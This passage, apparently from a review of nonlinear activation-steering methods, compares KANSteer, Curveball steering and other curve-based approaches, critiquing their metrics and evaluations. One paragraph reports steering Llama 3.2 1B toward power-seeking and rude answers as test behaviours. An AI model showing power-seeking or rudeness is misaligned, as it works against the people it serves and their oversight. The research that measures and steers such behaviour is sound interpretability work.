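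Their method, KANSteer, learns an encoder e, which turns an activation x into a single coordinate, and a curve γ, which turns the coordinate back into a position. Training makes differences along the curve match the differences between the five activations and penalises coordinates that come out in the wrong order. The analyst supplies the order but not the spacing, so "slightly wavy" doesn't have to be a quarter of the way along. To steer by an amount α, the method adds

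γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

to the activation. This steering vector depends on where the activation already is. On a circle, for example, a step of 10° anticlockwise from the rightmost point goes almost straight up, while the same step from the top goes almost straight left. If γ is a straight line in the direction w, the vector is αw everywhere, which is ordinary linear steering.

Images steered along the curve passed through the intermediate stages, while linear steering tended to keep the original look and then jump to the final one. Butt and colleagues also measured the distance between the steered images as a group and images prompted directly. With the fastest version of FLUX.1, it was 28.6 for the curve and 47.9 for the line. On new activations, the curve still left 47% of the difference between phrases unexplained, compared with 62% for the line.

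The researchers then fitted both methods to the first three phrases and steered towards all five. The curve again did better, with a distance of 61.7 against 89.1, and they take this as evidence that it captures a continuous structure. But outside the fitted range, only one term of γ remains, a fixed function of the coordinate multiplied by a single vector, so the extrapolated part is also a straight line.

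They also set the steering strength for each phrase by checking which strength produced the best-matching images, so the curve didn't have to predict how far along it "coily" lies. Leaving out a phrase from the middle would test interpolation more directly.

### When does the bend matter?

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how much curvature makes straight steering fail. They created two groups of artificial activations on patches of a sphere embedded in 512 dimensions and tried to move points from one group to the other. The sphere had a radius of 10/κ, and they varied the curvature κ from 0.1 to 20.

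Curveball steering uses polynomial kernel PCA, which builds new coordinates from products of the original ones. It moves the activation in a straight line in these coordinates and then converts the result back, which gives a curved path in activation space. At curvatures below 2, it and straight steering performed similarly. Above about 8, straight steering pushed points far off the surface, and above 10, Curveball steering pushed them only about a third as far off.

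At a curvature of 8, the sphere's radius is 1.25, but the strongest straight pushes were 20 units long. The length of the move relative to the radius is therefore what matters, and a short move along a strongly bent curve may need no correction. The exact size of the advantage is hard to interpret, because the curved method measures its strength in the new coordinates and equal strengths don't produce equal moves.

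For real models, Raval and colleagues estimate curvature by dividing the length of the shortest path on a learned surface by a straight-line distance. They treat ratios other than 1 as evidence against a flat geometry. But they measure the path in activation units and the straight line in the surface's own learned coordinates. If one unit in those coordinates corresponded to three in activation space, a flat surface would have a ratio of 3, so a high ratio alone doesn't show that the surface is curved.

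The results for language models are mixed. In Llama 3.2 1B, the curved method raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. For rudeness, the curved method raised a judge's score by 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 86 for straight steering. Each behaviour has just two labelled groups, so the experiment can't show whether the points between them represent intermediate degrees of the behaviour.

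### What each method needs

| Method | What the analyst supplies | What the method learns | How the researchers judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spline | labels, order, open or closed | anchor positions | naturalness, ordered output |
| Shortest path under a learned metric | answer tokens, two anchors | distances and a path | naturalness, probability of the target |
| Groups of dictionary vectors | nothing beforehand, an interpretation afterwards | which vectors belong together | agreement with known concepts |
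| Manifold Probe | a numerical value for every input | the curve and its dimensions | R² on new activations, predicted years |
| KANSteer | five phrases in order | spacing and the curve | similarity to directly prompted images |
| Curveball steering | two contrasting groups | curved coordinates | change in behaviour |

Only the dictionary method can find a variable that nobody named beforehand, but its test is the weakest, because a recognisable group may not have a meaningful order. The Manifold Probe has the best evidence that its curve describes individual activations, but it needs the most labels, probably tens of thousands for a large model.

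The scores can't be used to rank the methods, because each score measures something different. Some scores also rely on the labels or known order that the method was meant to do without. For example, Oozeer and colleagues judge their paths against a behaviour curve that they fit through labelled averages in a known order.
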